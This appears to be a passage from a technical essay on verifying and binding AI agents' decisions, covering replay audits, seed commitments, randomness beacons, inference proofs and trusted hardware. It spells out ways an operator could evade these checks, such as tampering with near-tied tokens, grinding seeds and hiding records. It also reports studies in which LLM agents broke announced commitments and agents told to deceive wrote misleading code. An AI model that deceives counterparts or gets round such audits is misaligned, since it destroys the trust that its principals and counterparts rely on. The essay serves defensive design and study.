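The second supplier replayed the deal and found that the reported "accept" scores 0.6. Whether this is evidence of cheating depends on how high honest providers can score.

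Suppose the verifier excuses any score that at least 1 percent of honest tokens would exceed. The table applies that limit to three of Karvonen and colleagues' honest setups, with the verifier running vLLM on one H200. The last column shows how often a dishonest operator could report acceptance in the offer example by switching "decline" to "accept" whenever the score stayed within the limit. Without cheating, the agent accepts 62 percent of the time.

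| Honest setup | Largest score excused | Acceptance rate with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, A100 | 0.00 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Hugging Face software | 2.26 | 94% |

The second supplier would have good grounds for complaint with the Llama model, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, the operator could blame rounding. The limits may even be too strict for decisions like this, because they come from all the tokens in ordinary text, and most of those have no alternative that is nearly as likely. When two options are about equally likely, noise in an honest run would exceed the limit more often.

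Repeated mismatches in the same direction are harder to attribute to rounding than a single mismatch. In the Qwen example on the A100, the operator would change about 13 decisions out of 100, all from "decline" to "accept". Rounding should flip roughly as many decisions in one direction as in the other, so the chance that all 13 would favour acceptance is about 1 in 8,000. A verifier who collects mismatches from many deals should therefore check who gained from them as well as how large they are.

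The usual average would miss this kind of cheating. One score of 0.6 raises the average of a 1,000-token batch by only 0.0006, whereas using the wrong seed throughout raised Llama's average to about 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug that made the sampler ignore the logits at one token in a hundred and pick one of the top two tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, they couldn't detect the bug from the usual average, but they detected it perfectly with batches of 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme scores. This method helps against large, rare errors, but an operator who changes only near-ties doesn't produce extreme scores.

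An operator can hide tampering even more easily when the agent reasons before it decides. Changing the final word is risky, because after a long argument for declining, "accept" would probably be far behind the expected token and get a high score. But the operator can change a near-tied token early in the reasoning, let the model continue, and check whether the reasoning now leads to acceptance. If it doesn't, the operator can try another token. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, just under 1 percent of tokens failed to match, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would contain dozens of innocent mismatches. The change that altered the decision would be hard to pick out among them, and every later token would follow correctly from the altered text.

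The most direct remedy is to remove the noise by having both sides use the same hardware and batch-invariant kernels. The verifier can then treat any difference in output as a violation. *EigenAI* (2026) takes this approach. Its provider issues a receipt that states the seed and decoding rule, and anyone with the right setup can check the output against it. In 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs, the logits and tokens always matched exactly. An A100 gave slightly different logits, so the system needs a separate group of verifiers for each type of GPU.

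### Getting the full input

Replay also requires the exact text that the model received. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B by sending them 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. A verifier with the wrong system prompt can therefore mistake an honest provider for a dishonest one.

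For an agent, the input also includes everything its tools returned. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for finding the causes of agents' failures, records every input that could vary between runs, so that the software around the model can rerun exactly. It treats the model as the one part it can't reliably repeat on a hosted service, and reports how often the replayed action matches the original.

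The purchasing agent's operator may not want to hand over all this material, especially a system prompt that contains the agent's price limit. A developer with a proprietary model won't release its weights either. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't use their methods on closed models, although the developer can use them to check its own service.

A trusted auditor could receive the prompt, the tool results and access to the weights in confidence, then publish only the verdict. The auditor would need the agent's full reasoning rather than a summary, because the seed's noise applies to every token the model generates. Many hosted models show customers only summaries. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a way to detect a substituted model from summaries alone. This method can help establish which model answered,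 but it can't connect a particular decision to a seed.

### Making a later check count beforehand

Even a perfect replay can't prevent cheating, because it happens after the agent has acted. By the time Alice finds out that Bob's agent departed from its declared seed, she has already paid. A commitment has to influence her before she decides whether to pay, so she needs a reason to expect that Bob won't cheat.

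A penalty can make the declared seed a binding commitment, like the forfeit in Schelling's house-buying example, and an auditor can get evidence of cheating by rerunning the agent with that seed. The penalty deters cheating if its size, multiplied by the chance that cheating is audited and detected, exceeds the gain. Suppose an operator would gain $2,000 by reversing a decision, an auditor checks one deal in ten, and a check detects cheating half the time. The penalty then has to exceed $40,000. An operator that could close down and disappear would need to deposit the money in advance.

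Penalties also give the counterpart a reason to cause false alarms. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors and make an honest provider fail. A supplier that could collect $40,000 for a failed check would have a reason to look for such a prompt. An exact-match system avoids this problem, as does paying the penalty to someone other than the counterpart.

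Random audits reduce the computation needed for checking. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a provider that cheats on 10 percent of requests and a check that catches only 1 percent of bad replies but never flags an honest one. Auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95 percent chance of catching the provider, however many requests it serves. *INTELLECT-2* checks randomly chosen batches of work, paying for valid ones and penalising invalid ones. The machines' owners don't know which batches will be checked, so they have a reason to do all of them honestly.

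Random audits work well against a provider that cheats regularly, but they can easily miss cheating on a single valuable deal. If an operator cheats on one deal in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 random audits to have a 95 percent chance of catching it, even if the check itself never fails. Lim and Yong (2026) make a related point in *Seal, Then Sample*: repeated independent audits raise the chance of detection, but an auditor who checks a request only once has only one chance to catch cheating on it. It would be safer to replay every decision in large deals and use random audits only for small ones.

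The auditor should also choose from deals that have already taken place, so that the provider has to record the seed and input for every deal before it knows which ones will be checked. Sending the provider test questions at temperature zero is easier, because replaying them takes no seed, and it exposes honest mistakes such as a wrong template. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could serve the declared model at temperature zero and a worse one at every other setting.

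An operator might claim to have lost the records of a deal it doesn't want checked. Lim and Yong note that a provider can refuse to answer once it knows what the auditor wants to check, and they leave the penalty for refusal to whoever runs the service. For the seed to work as a commitment, that penalty should be at least as large as the one for cheating, or a dishonest operator would always claim to have lost the records. The auditor also has to be independent, or the operator could pay it to overlook a mismatch.

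## Proofs of correct sampling, and who may choose the seed

An honest auditor with complete records can confirm that the declared seed produces the reported reply, but the operator may have chosen that seed because it liked the reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the probabilities and the seed together determine the token. Anyone who picks the seed after seeing the probabilities therefore also picks the token.

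### Seed grinding

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 10 percent chance of declining a certain offer, and its operator wants it to decline. The operator can try seed grinding, which here means privately running the agent with 20 different seeds to find one that produces a refusal. The chance that none of them does is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the operator has about an 88 percent chance of finding one. If the operator declares only that seed, the refusal will pass Karvonen and colleagues' replay test, because the seed does produce it.

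| Chance of the wanted action per seed | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

Grinding takes the least compute when the decision is the agent's first token. The operator computes the logits once and then only has to add different noise for each seed, so it can test huge numbers of seeds with almost no extra compute. If the agent reasons for 5,000 tokens before deciding, the operator has to do a new run for every seed, but 20 runs still cost little compared with the value of a large order.

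Greedy decoding has no seed to grind, but the operator can grind the input instead. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in verifiable random functions, which use a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking output that anyone can check. The same input always gives the same output, so a party who can influence the input can compute many candidates in private and submit the best one. A greedy agent is also a fixed function, so the operator can reword the system prompt or reorder the documents the agent reads, much as the counterpart can search for a favourable wording, as described earlier. If each wording has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a refusal, the chance that at least one of 20 wordings produces one is again 88 percent.

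Yeoh and colleagues also warn that the party that holds the key could collude with the party that chooses the input. A provider that computed its seeds from a secret key could tell a favoured supplier which wording would win the order.

Letting the agent make up its own seed doesn't help. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which several models each generated 1,000 "random" 16-character strings. Every model overused some of the 95 available characters, such as # and @, and hardly used others. Someone who knew which characters a model overused could guess its likelier seeds.

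### Publishing a hash and revealing the seed later

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string. In practice, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or work back from the hash to a long random input. An operator can use one to fix its seed without disclosing it:

1. The operator draws a long random number in private.
2. It publishes the number's hash.
3. The counterpart acts or sends its message, and the agent runs with the number as its seed.
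4. The operator reveals the number. Anyone can hash it, compare the result with the published hash and replay the run.

The number has to be long, because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a counterpart could hash them all to find the match. The protocol in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026), which draws audit samples from secret datasets, adds 32 random bytes to each item before hashing it.

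This method lets an agent publish its probabilities while hiding the draw. For example, Bob can announce that his auditing agent turns each day's seed into a number between 0 and 1 and inspects if the number is below 0.25. He publishes the seed's hash every morning and the seed itself every evening. Alice, the contractor, knows the inspection rate but not whether an inspection is coming that day.

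The evening reveal also keeps Bob to his word. Each inspection lowers his payoff by 1, so he would rather skip it if Alice is complying anyway. If he skips one that the seed required, she finds out that evening and has a reason to start cheating.

But Bob can still grind seeds before he publishes the hash. He knows the rule, so each morning he could try seeds until he finds one that leads to no inspection. Grinding is harder in a negotiation if the operator has to publish the hash before it sees the counterpart's message. It becomes easy again if the counterpart can submit only a whole-dollar price, since the operator can test each seed on every possible price.

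### Combining seeds from both parties

Bob can't grind his number if the final seed also depends on a number from Alice. After he publishes his hash, she sends him a random number, and the agent's seed is the hash of the two numbers together. As with the XOR seed described earlier, the result is random if at least one of the two numbers is. Bob has to fix his number before he sees Alice's. She doesn't learn his until the evening, so she has to choose hers without knowing it and still can't predict the draw.

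The order of these steps matters because if Bob sent his number openly at the start, Alice could try many numbers and send the one that gave her the best result. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a similar scheme for a network of computers that check one another's work. Each computer publishes a commitment to its intermediate results, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which results the others will check. The paper includes a proof that no participant can predict the selection when it commits, if the protocol computes the hash only after everyone has posted. But if the computers post one at a time, the last one can see the other commitments and try variants of its own.

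Bob still learns the final seed before Alice. If he dislikes it, he can claim that his server crashed and ask to start again. If the agent declines 38 percent of the time, one free restart raises his chance of getting a refusal to 62 percent. A restart on the same order should reuse the same numbers, and failing to reveal should carry the same penalty as cheating.

### Using a public randomness beacon

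A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule. Karamuk and colleagues use one called drand, which a network of independent organisations runs together. It publishes a number every three seconds, and nobody can predict or alter that number unless enough of the organisations collude. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The owner of a dataset hashes every item and signs the list of hashes, along with the number of the current beacon round.
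2. It sends the list to several independent servers, which record the arrival time. They reject the list unless it arrives at least a second before the beacon round two after the current one.
3. The beacon publishes that later round.
4. The beacon's number and the hash of the list together determine which items the owner has to show the auditors.

The same timing would work for an agent's seed. Before anyone knows the seed, the operator would have to register a hash of everything else that affects the reply, including the weights, system prompt, decoding settings, stored tool results and the counterpart's message. Otherwise, the operator could try 20 system prompts after the beacon round, which would be as easy as trying 20 seeds.

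The beacon's number is public as soon as it appears. This is harmless if the counterpart has already sent its message, but it would tell Alice which days Bob's agent will inspect. Bob can avoid this by publishing the hash of a secret number beforehand, then hashing that number together with the beacon's to get the seed. He then can't steer the seed, Alice can't predict it, and she doesn't have to contribute a number.

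In a conversation, the agent needs a new beacon round for every turn, because a counterpart that already knows the seed can search for a wording of its next message that produces the reply it wants. With drand, the wait would be three to six seconds per turn, or up to a minute over ten turns.

Tool results cause a similar problem because they arrive in the middle of a run. An operator that controls its own stock database could try several stock levels and see which one makes the agent decline. The agent should either fetch this information before the beacon round or draw a new seed after each result.

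### Registering several inputs and keeping one

A beacon doesn't help if the operator can register 20 versions of the system prompt, wait for the beacon's number and then declare the version that gave the best result. Each version is another try, so an action with a 10 percent chance per try again has an 88 percent chance of turning up at least once. Lim and Yong point out that letting someone choose which past beacon round to use has the same effect.

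Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones and the auditors see a random 100, the owner has a 35 percent chance that no bad item comes up. If the owner secretly registers five versions and shows only the best, that chance rises to 88 percent.

Their remedy is to agree on a name for each audit in advance. Every server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor requires a receipt from each server. After the draw, the auditor also asks the servers directly what they hold, so the owner can't abandon a bad draw and blame a server that failed to respond. The rule works if at least one of the required servers is honest. However, an honest owner fails the audit if even one server genuinely fails.

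For a purchasing agent, the name could be an order number that the supplier assigns. An operator can easily create many signing keys, so the supplier also has to know which firm controls each key. Otherwise, the operator could place the same order under several identities.

Yeoh and colleagues want to avoid relying on the organisations that run the beacon at all, since nobody could prove that a number was fresh if all of them colluded. In their protocol, a quantum computer must solve a new problem derived from the latest blockchain entry faster than an ordinary computer could fake the answer. Checking the answer takes a lot of computation, though, and for most business deals collusion across drand's network is probably a smaller risk than an operator tampering with its own agent.

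### Proving the computation without revealing it

Even with a fair seed, a counterpart needs evidence that the provider used it. Replay provides this evidence only if an auditor can see the weights and the whole input. A zero-knowledge proof avoids that disclosure. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and writes the model's computation as a very large system of equations. It then produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying the equations and matching the commitment. A verifier can check the proof without learning the weights.

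*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presents an early system of this kind for language models, which needed 803 seconds to prove one inference with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Newer systems save work by checking only part of the computation. Lim and Yong prove randomly chosen sections of it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) audits selected layers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks how the provider drew the tokens.

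| Source | Parameters | Part checked | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 13 billion | All of it | 803 s | 4 s |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 sections | 1,259 s | 46 s |
| Baser and colleagues | 13 billion | Selected layers | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Song | 0.6 billion | 153 random checks | 450 s | 11 s |

The tests used different hardware and prove different things, so a shorter time doesn't mean a better system.

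Sun and colleagues' system generates proofs for an integer version of the model, because the proof's equations can't easily represent floating-point rounding. Many negotiations end up in near-ties, where Song notes that the served model can diverge from the integer version. An honest provider then can't produce a proof of the reply it gave.

One way around this is to serve customers the integer version. According to Song, the FlashProve system produces this kind of proof for a model with 400 billion parameters, using greedy decoding or a fixed seed. Proving takes about 72 times as long, per GPU, as reading the prompt does on an ordinary server. That is too expensive for every customer query but would be a small cost in a million-dollar deal.

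### Proofs of randomly chosen sections

In Lim and Yong's method, the provider first commits to all the values that pass between sections of the computation. A random challenge then selects a few sections, and the provider proves those sections along with the first and last, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

If three of 161 sections are chosen at random, a single false section has a 1.9 percent chance of being selected. Lim and Yong calculate that 160 independent audits of the same false computation would be needed for a 95 percent chance of catching it. A provider that cheats on one important decision is therefore unlikely to be caught by a single audit. Proving every section avoids this problem but takes longer. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving all 47 sections took 1,256 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for seven of them.

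If the challenge depends only on the provider's commitments, it is open to grinding. The provider can invent some intermediate values, see which sections the challenge selects, and try again until the challenge misses the false ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require the challenge to use an outside number, such as a beacon round, that arrives after the provider has registered one set of commitments.

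The method supports only greedy decoding, so it can't prove that an agent followed a seed. It also uses an integer version of the model, which picked the same top token as the floating-point version at only about 85 percent of positions. An operator that tested the floating-point version and deployed the integer one could find its agent making quite different deals. The prototype also doesn't completely hide the model's weights.

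### Cheap audits of a model's layers

In Baser and colleagues' method, the provider commits to the model's activations, and the verifier then picks some layers and recomputes a few of their values. The method adds only about 1 percent to the time of an ordinary run, and the verifier needs the model's weights but no GPU. In tests, it detected 96 percent of attacks, compared with 83 percent for TOPLOC, the fingerprint method of Ong and colleagues. The researchers got similar results with newer models of 9 to 14 billion parameters.

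The verifier can focus on the layers that most affect the output, but a provider that knows this can tamper with the others. When the verifier always checked the most sensitive layers, it never caught such a provider, but only about 4 percent of the attacks changed the output. When it chose layers completely at random, about 20 percent of the attacks went undetected, and about 11 percent both went undetected and changed the output. Baser and colleagues suggest mixing the two approaches.

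These audits give statistical evidence, not proof that the whole computation was correct. They can miss changes in unchecked layers or within the allowed rounding error, and they depend on an honest one-time setup. They also cover only the computation that produces the probabilities, so showing that a particular seed turned those probabilities into "decline" still requires replaying the draw.

### A proof that includes the random draw

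Song's system addresses this directly. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, hidden prompts, temperature, top-p setting and a secret sampling key. For each request, the client and the provider each contribute a random number. The provider then picks every token by the following rule:

1. Compute the probabilities at the declared temperature and apply the top-p filter.
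2. Divide the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens and add up the probabilities in each group.
3. Use the key, the two random numbers and the token's position to generate Gumbel noise for each group. Add it to the logarithm of the group's total probability, and pick the group with the highest score.
4. Use another number generated from the key to pick one token in that group according to the tokens' probabilities.

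The result has the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Grouping reduces the computation needed for the proof, because a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens needs only 4,748 noise values per step.

The identifier also lets a counterpart check, without reading the secret system prompt, that the operator hasn't changed it, because any change produces a new identifier. In a test on a real model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones, including one with an altered hidden prompt and one with an altered reply.

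The proof allows for rounding without giving the provider much room to exploit near-ties. By Song's estimate for logits computed in a 32-bit format, a dishonest provider could use this tolerance to raise the chance of "accept" in the offer example from 62 percent to at most about 63 percent. The replay limits discussed earlier would allow 75 or 94 percent.

However, this limit applies only to tokens that the proof checks. By default, Song's system guarantees that fewer than half of the tokens broke the sampling rule. That is enough to expose a provider that used a cheaper model throughout, but an agent's decision can depend on one token. If a reply has 1,000 tokens, the 51 token checks in Song's test have a 5 percent chance of including that token. Even with 691 token checks, the strictest setting Song lists, the chance is only about 50 percent.

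The provider can also grind the random number it contributes. It draws this number after receiving the request, so it can try 20 numbers, keep the reply it likes best and still produce a valid proof. Song explicitly excludes this attack and other small changes to the output from the system's guarantee. The provider could close most of this gap by publishing a hash of its number before the client sends its own number, but the proof would then also have to show that the number the provider used matches the hash.

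The system doesn't establish that tool results are true. Its first version also doesn't cover requests where the customer chooses the sampling settings, so an operator that rents a model would have to use the provider's temperature setting.

Proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. To limit the computation, Song suggests proving about 1 percent of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to them all. The largest model with a complete proof of this kind has 4 billion parameters, and that test used only six random checks. A purchasing agent built on a much larger model can't yet use the system for every decision.

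Unlike a later audit, a proof can stop a false message from taking effect if the counterpart waits for it. For example, a supplier could agree to treat "accept" as binding only once a valid proof arrives. This works for messages, but it can't make Bob deliver after Alice has paid.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, which prevents even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement identifying the program it is running. An operator could put the model, system prompt and sampling procedure inside this environment, and a counterpart could check the attestation before dealing with the agent.

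This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. Song cites tests in which it reduced an H100 GPU's throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 percent with one. It also protects every token, including the one that decides the deal.

In return, the counterpart has to trust the chipmaker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attack. *Conditional Recall* lists attacks that extract secrets by observing a processor's timing or memory access patterns. A secret price limit could leak this way even if the program ran correctly. Song adds that this approach ties the provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, two other kinds of AI chip.

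Trusted hardware can bind an agent before it acts, because the attestation is available before Alice pays. Suppose Bob sells a data file and puts the only copy of its decryption key inside the protected program. The program releases the key when it receives payment, and Bob can't make it do anything else. Alice therefore has a reason to pay, as she would with an agent that always cooperates. If Bob sells physical goods, the program can output a promise to deliver them, but it can't make Bob ship them.

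Bob can also switch the machine off or control what it receives. If the program draws a new seed each time it starts, he can restart it until he likes the answer. The program should therefore take its seed from a beacon round or from both parties' numbers, and refuse to run twice on the same order. *Conditional Recall* describes one-time programs, which delete their secrets after one run so that nobody can run them again.

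The paper's main proposal is to use trusted hardware to make an agent forget information. Selling information is difficult because a buyer wants to inspect it before paying but has no need to pay after seeing it. With trusted hardware, the buyer's agent can read the information inside the protected program and delete it if it decides not to buy. The seller can check beforehand that the program will do this. The agent's refusal could still carry some of the information out, so the program should let it send only a price or a plain "no".

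## Who controls a deployed agent's decoding, and what else could bind it

Beacon seeds, sampling proofs and trusted hardware help only if someone can set an agent's decoding rule and keep it set. Operators that rent a model often can't, and in 2026 two of the largest providers withdrew the settings that operators could have used to try to control decoding.

### Whose commitment a decoding rule is

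Software outside the model applies the decoding rule, so the rule can't be the model's own commitment. If the model writes "I am running at temperature zero", that doesn't change the temperature setting.

An operator that rents a model sends the provider text and settings, and the provider decides what to do with them. If the operator announces that its agent uses greedy decoding, it is therefore making a claim about how another company runs the model.

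The provider controls the decoding rule but has no stake in the deal, so it loses nothing if a purchasing agent departs from its declared rule and the supplier loses an order. The provider could make the commitment itself by guaranteeing the decoding settings to the counterpart, as EigenAI does with its receipts. Without that guarantee, the operator is promising settings that only the provider can deliver.

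### What hosted models let an operator set

According to Google's July 2026 guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the service now ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The change also applies to all later Gemini models, and future generations will return an error if a request includes these settings.

For a commitment, an API that ignores a setting is worse than one that rejects it. An operator that still sends a temperature of zero gets an ordinary reply and no error, so it may tell its counterparts in good faith that the agent uses greedy decoding when it doesn't. Google suggests putting explicit rules in the system instruction to improve determinism. They may make the agent more consistent, but the operator can rewrite them before the next message.

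Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 do the same, and Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return an error. In August, Anthropic removed the three settings from the message functions of its Python library.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the changes from Opus 5 and doesn't mention sampling, so the restriction presumably remains. With Opus 5.5, operators also can no longer switch off the model's reasoning or force it to call a tool, though they can still require a reply in a fixed format.

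OpenAI has offered a seed setting but doesn't guarantee that it will make outputs identical. In its *Advanced usage* guide, OpenAI describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when the seed and all other settings match. In its developer cookbook, it calls this a best effort and says replies may occasionally differ even if nothing has changed. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, labels the seed a preview feature and says a higher limit on reply length generally makes replies less deterministic.

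OpenAI may be phasing out even this seed. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference recommends Responses for new projects. Another reply in the thread suggests setting top-p to one millionth, which leaves only the most likely token and is therefore equivalent to greedy decoding. This works only on models that accept the setting. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that the small GPT-5 models accepted only a temperature of 1.

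An operator using one of the newest Claude or Gemini models can't choose greedy decoding. If the model also doesn't accept a seed, the provider draws the tokens with random numbers that no outsider sees, and nobody can replay the draw.

A counterpart can still estimate the agent's probabilities. If the operator publishes its full prompt, a supplier can rent the same model, submit its offer 100 times and count the acceptances. This is mixed-strategy simulation, and the supplier pays for only 100 replies. However, the operator can run the agent repeatedly and send only the reply it prefers. This has the same effect as seed grinding, except that the operator has no seed to declare afterwards.

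### Running an open-weight model

An operator that downloads an open-weight model can choose any decoding rule. For example, Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, used ollama, a program for running models locally, to run models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.8, and repeated part of the experiment at zero. Such an operator can also add batch-invariant kernels and a seed.

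An operator that runs the model itself has the control it needs to make a commitment, but it can also undo that commitment whenever it likes. The restriction therefore has to come from outside, through an auditor that can draw on a deposit or through trusted hardware. The operator and the other party could also pay an independent host to run the model and accept changes only if both agree.

Open weights have the further advantage that no provider can withdraw them. Both sides can keep a copy, agree on its hash and rerun a disputed decision years later.

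### How updates and retirements end a commitment

A rented model lasts only as long as the provider keeps it in service. Anthropic's recent retirements have come about two months after their announcement:

| Model | Announcement | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

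Choosing a dated version only delays the problem. OpenAI plans to shut down the 13 November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. A supplier's three-year contract would therefore outlast the agent the supplier had tested, and the operator's promise about that agent's decoding would lapse. Researchers can ask Anthropic for continued access to retired models, which might help an auditor but wouldn't keep the agent in commercial use.

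A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply to identify the weights and configuration behind it, and according to the cookbook, updates may change it a few times a year. The operator sees this fingerprint and could pass it on to the counterpart, who would have to trust the operator to report it accurately.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three models already in service carried a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. Text from one of them, Sonnet 4.6, may lack the watermark if the operator has changed the temperature. This suggests the watermark affects how the service draws tokens, as many text watermarks do. If so, the decoding rule now includes a step that the operator didn't choose.

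The operator can change the rest of the agent too. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, an operator can replace the model, system prompt or tools for a single session while leaving the stored agent unchanged. A supplier that inspected the stored agent might then deal with a different one.

A newer check limits some changes within a conversation. When an operator sends earlier reasoning back to Opus 5.5, the service checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any message before that reasoning has changed. But the operator can still add new instructions later in the conversation or start a new one, and the counterpart sees none of this.

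### What announcements are worth

If decoding can't bind an agent, the simplest alternative is for the agent to announce what it will do. Shi and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents over ten rounds, recording each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. They used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the diner's dilemma, one of the games, the agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but everyone's reward is 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in this game. In another game, where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 percent and Claude broke none.

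Most of these departures were already in the private plan, so sampling noise at the final step explains little of the problem. But in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice or everyone would lose, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 percent of its departures. Fixing the decoding rule wouldn't have bound it to its plan, because it made the final choice after reading the other agents' announcements. The written plans also may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

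A broken announcement can still be informative. When all five diners ran on Llama, they broke 98.4 percent of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. A counterpart who expected the opposite of each announcement would nearly always have been right, although nothing bound Llama to continue this pattern.

Believing announcements lowered an agent's payoff in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after reading all the other announcements.

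Lorè and Heydari found a more useful effect of non-binding messages, which can make cooperation less erratic from round to round. Pairs of small models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, 100 times in each of six settings, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The researchers measured how far the average cooperation rate strayed from a smooth curve over the ten rounds. For Qwen 2.5 7B in a business setting, messages reduced this deviation from 0.41 to 0.005. Falcon 3 7B was already fairly steady and changed much less.

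This makes a group's average behaviour easier to predict, but it gives a counterpart less information about the particular agent it faces. Steady behaviour also isn't necessarily cooperative, since an agent can defect every time.

### Handing the decision to a short program

An operator can instead let a short program make the decision and show that program to the counterpart, as in the theory of program games. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this calls for source code instead of a neural network because another agent can't interpret a network's millions of weights, while a language model can read code and estimate what it will do.

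Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for about 88 percent of the programs when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the class names, and for about 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Across all the models, accuracy was significantly lower for programs that used random numbers.

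Newer models would probably do better, but a counterpart can run the program instead of relying on reading its code, which is how the researchers found the correct answers. If the program is deterministic and accepts only a short form, like the whole-dollar price form described earlier, the counterpart can even try every possible input.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, every program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. Between stages, the agents saw the results and could rewrite their programs. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped.

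The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote code meant mainly to mislead, and they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and relied more on how the opponent had played after that. Publishing the code therefore doesn't guarantee that the other side will use it.

Each program bound its agent for only ten rounds, after which the agent could submit a new one. A commitment needs someone to stop the agent from replacing its program. The program should also be simple, because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Lin and colleagues cite this result, known as Rice's theorem.

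### Mediators and contracts

A published program can also act for both sides. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents delegate their moves to a mediator whose full plan they could read beforehand. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Alice gets 2 by delegating too. If she defects herself, the mediator defects for Bob and she gets 1. If Bob doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Alice, so she gets the same as if she had defected herself. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than defecting.

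Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three other arrangements in four games played by six models. The other arrangements were repeated play against the same opponent, play against changing opponents whose past behaviour the players could see, and contracts that moved payoffs between players depending on their actions. Under mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and voted on them.

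| Arrangement | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with opponents' own records | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier opponents' records too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On this scale, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

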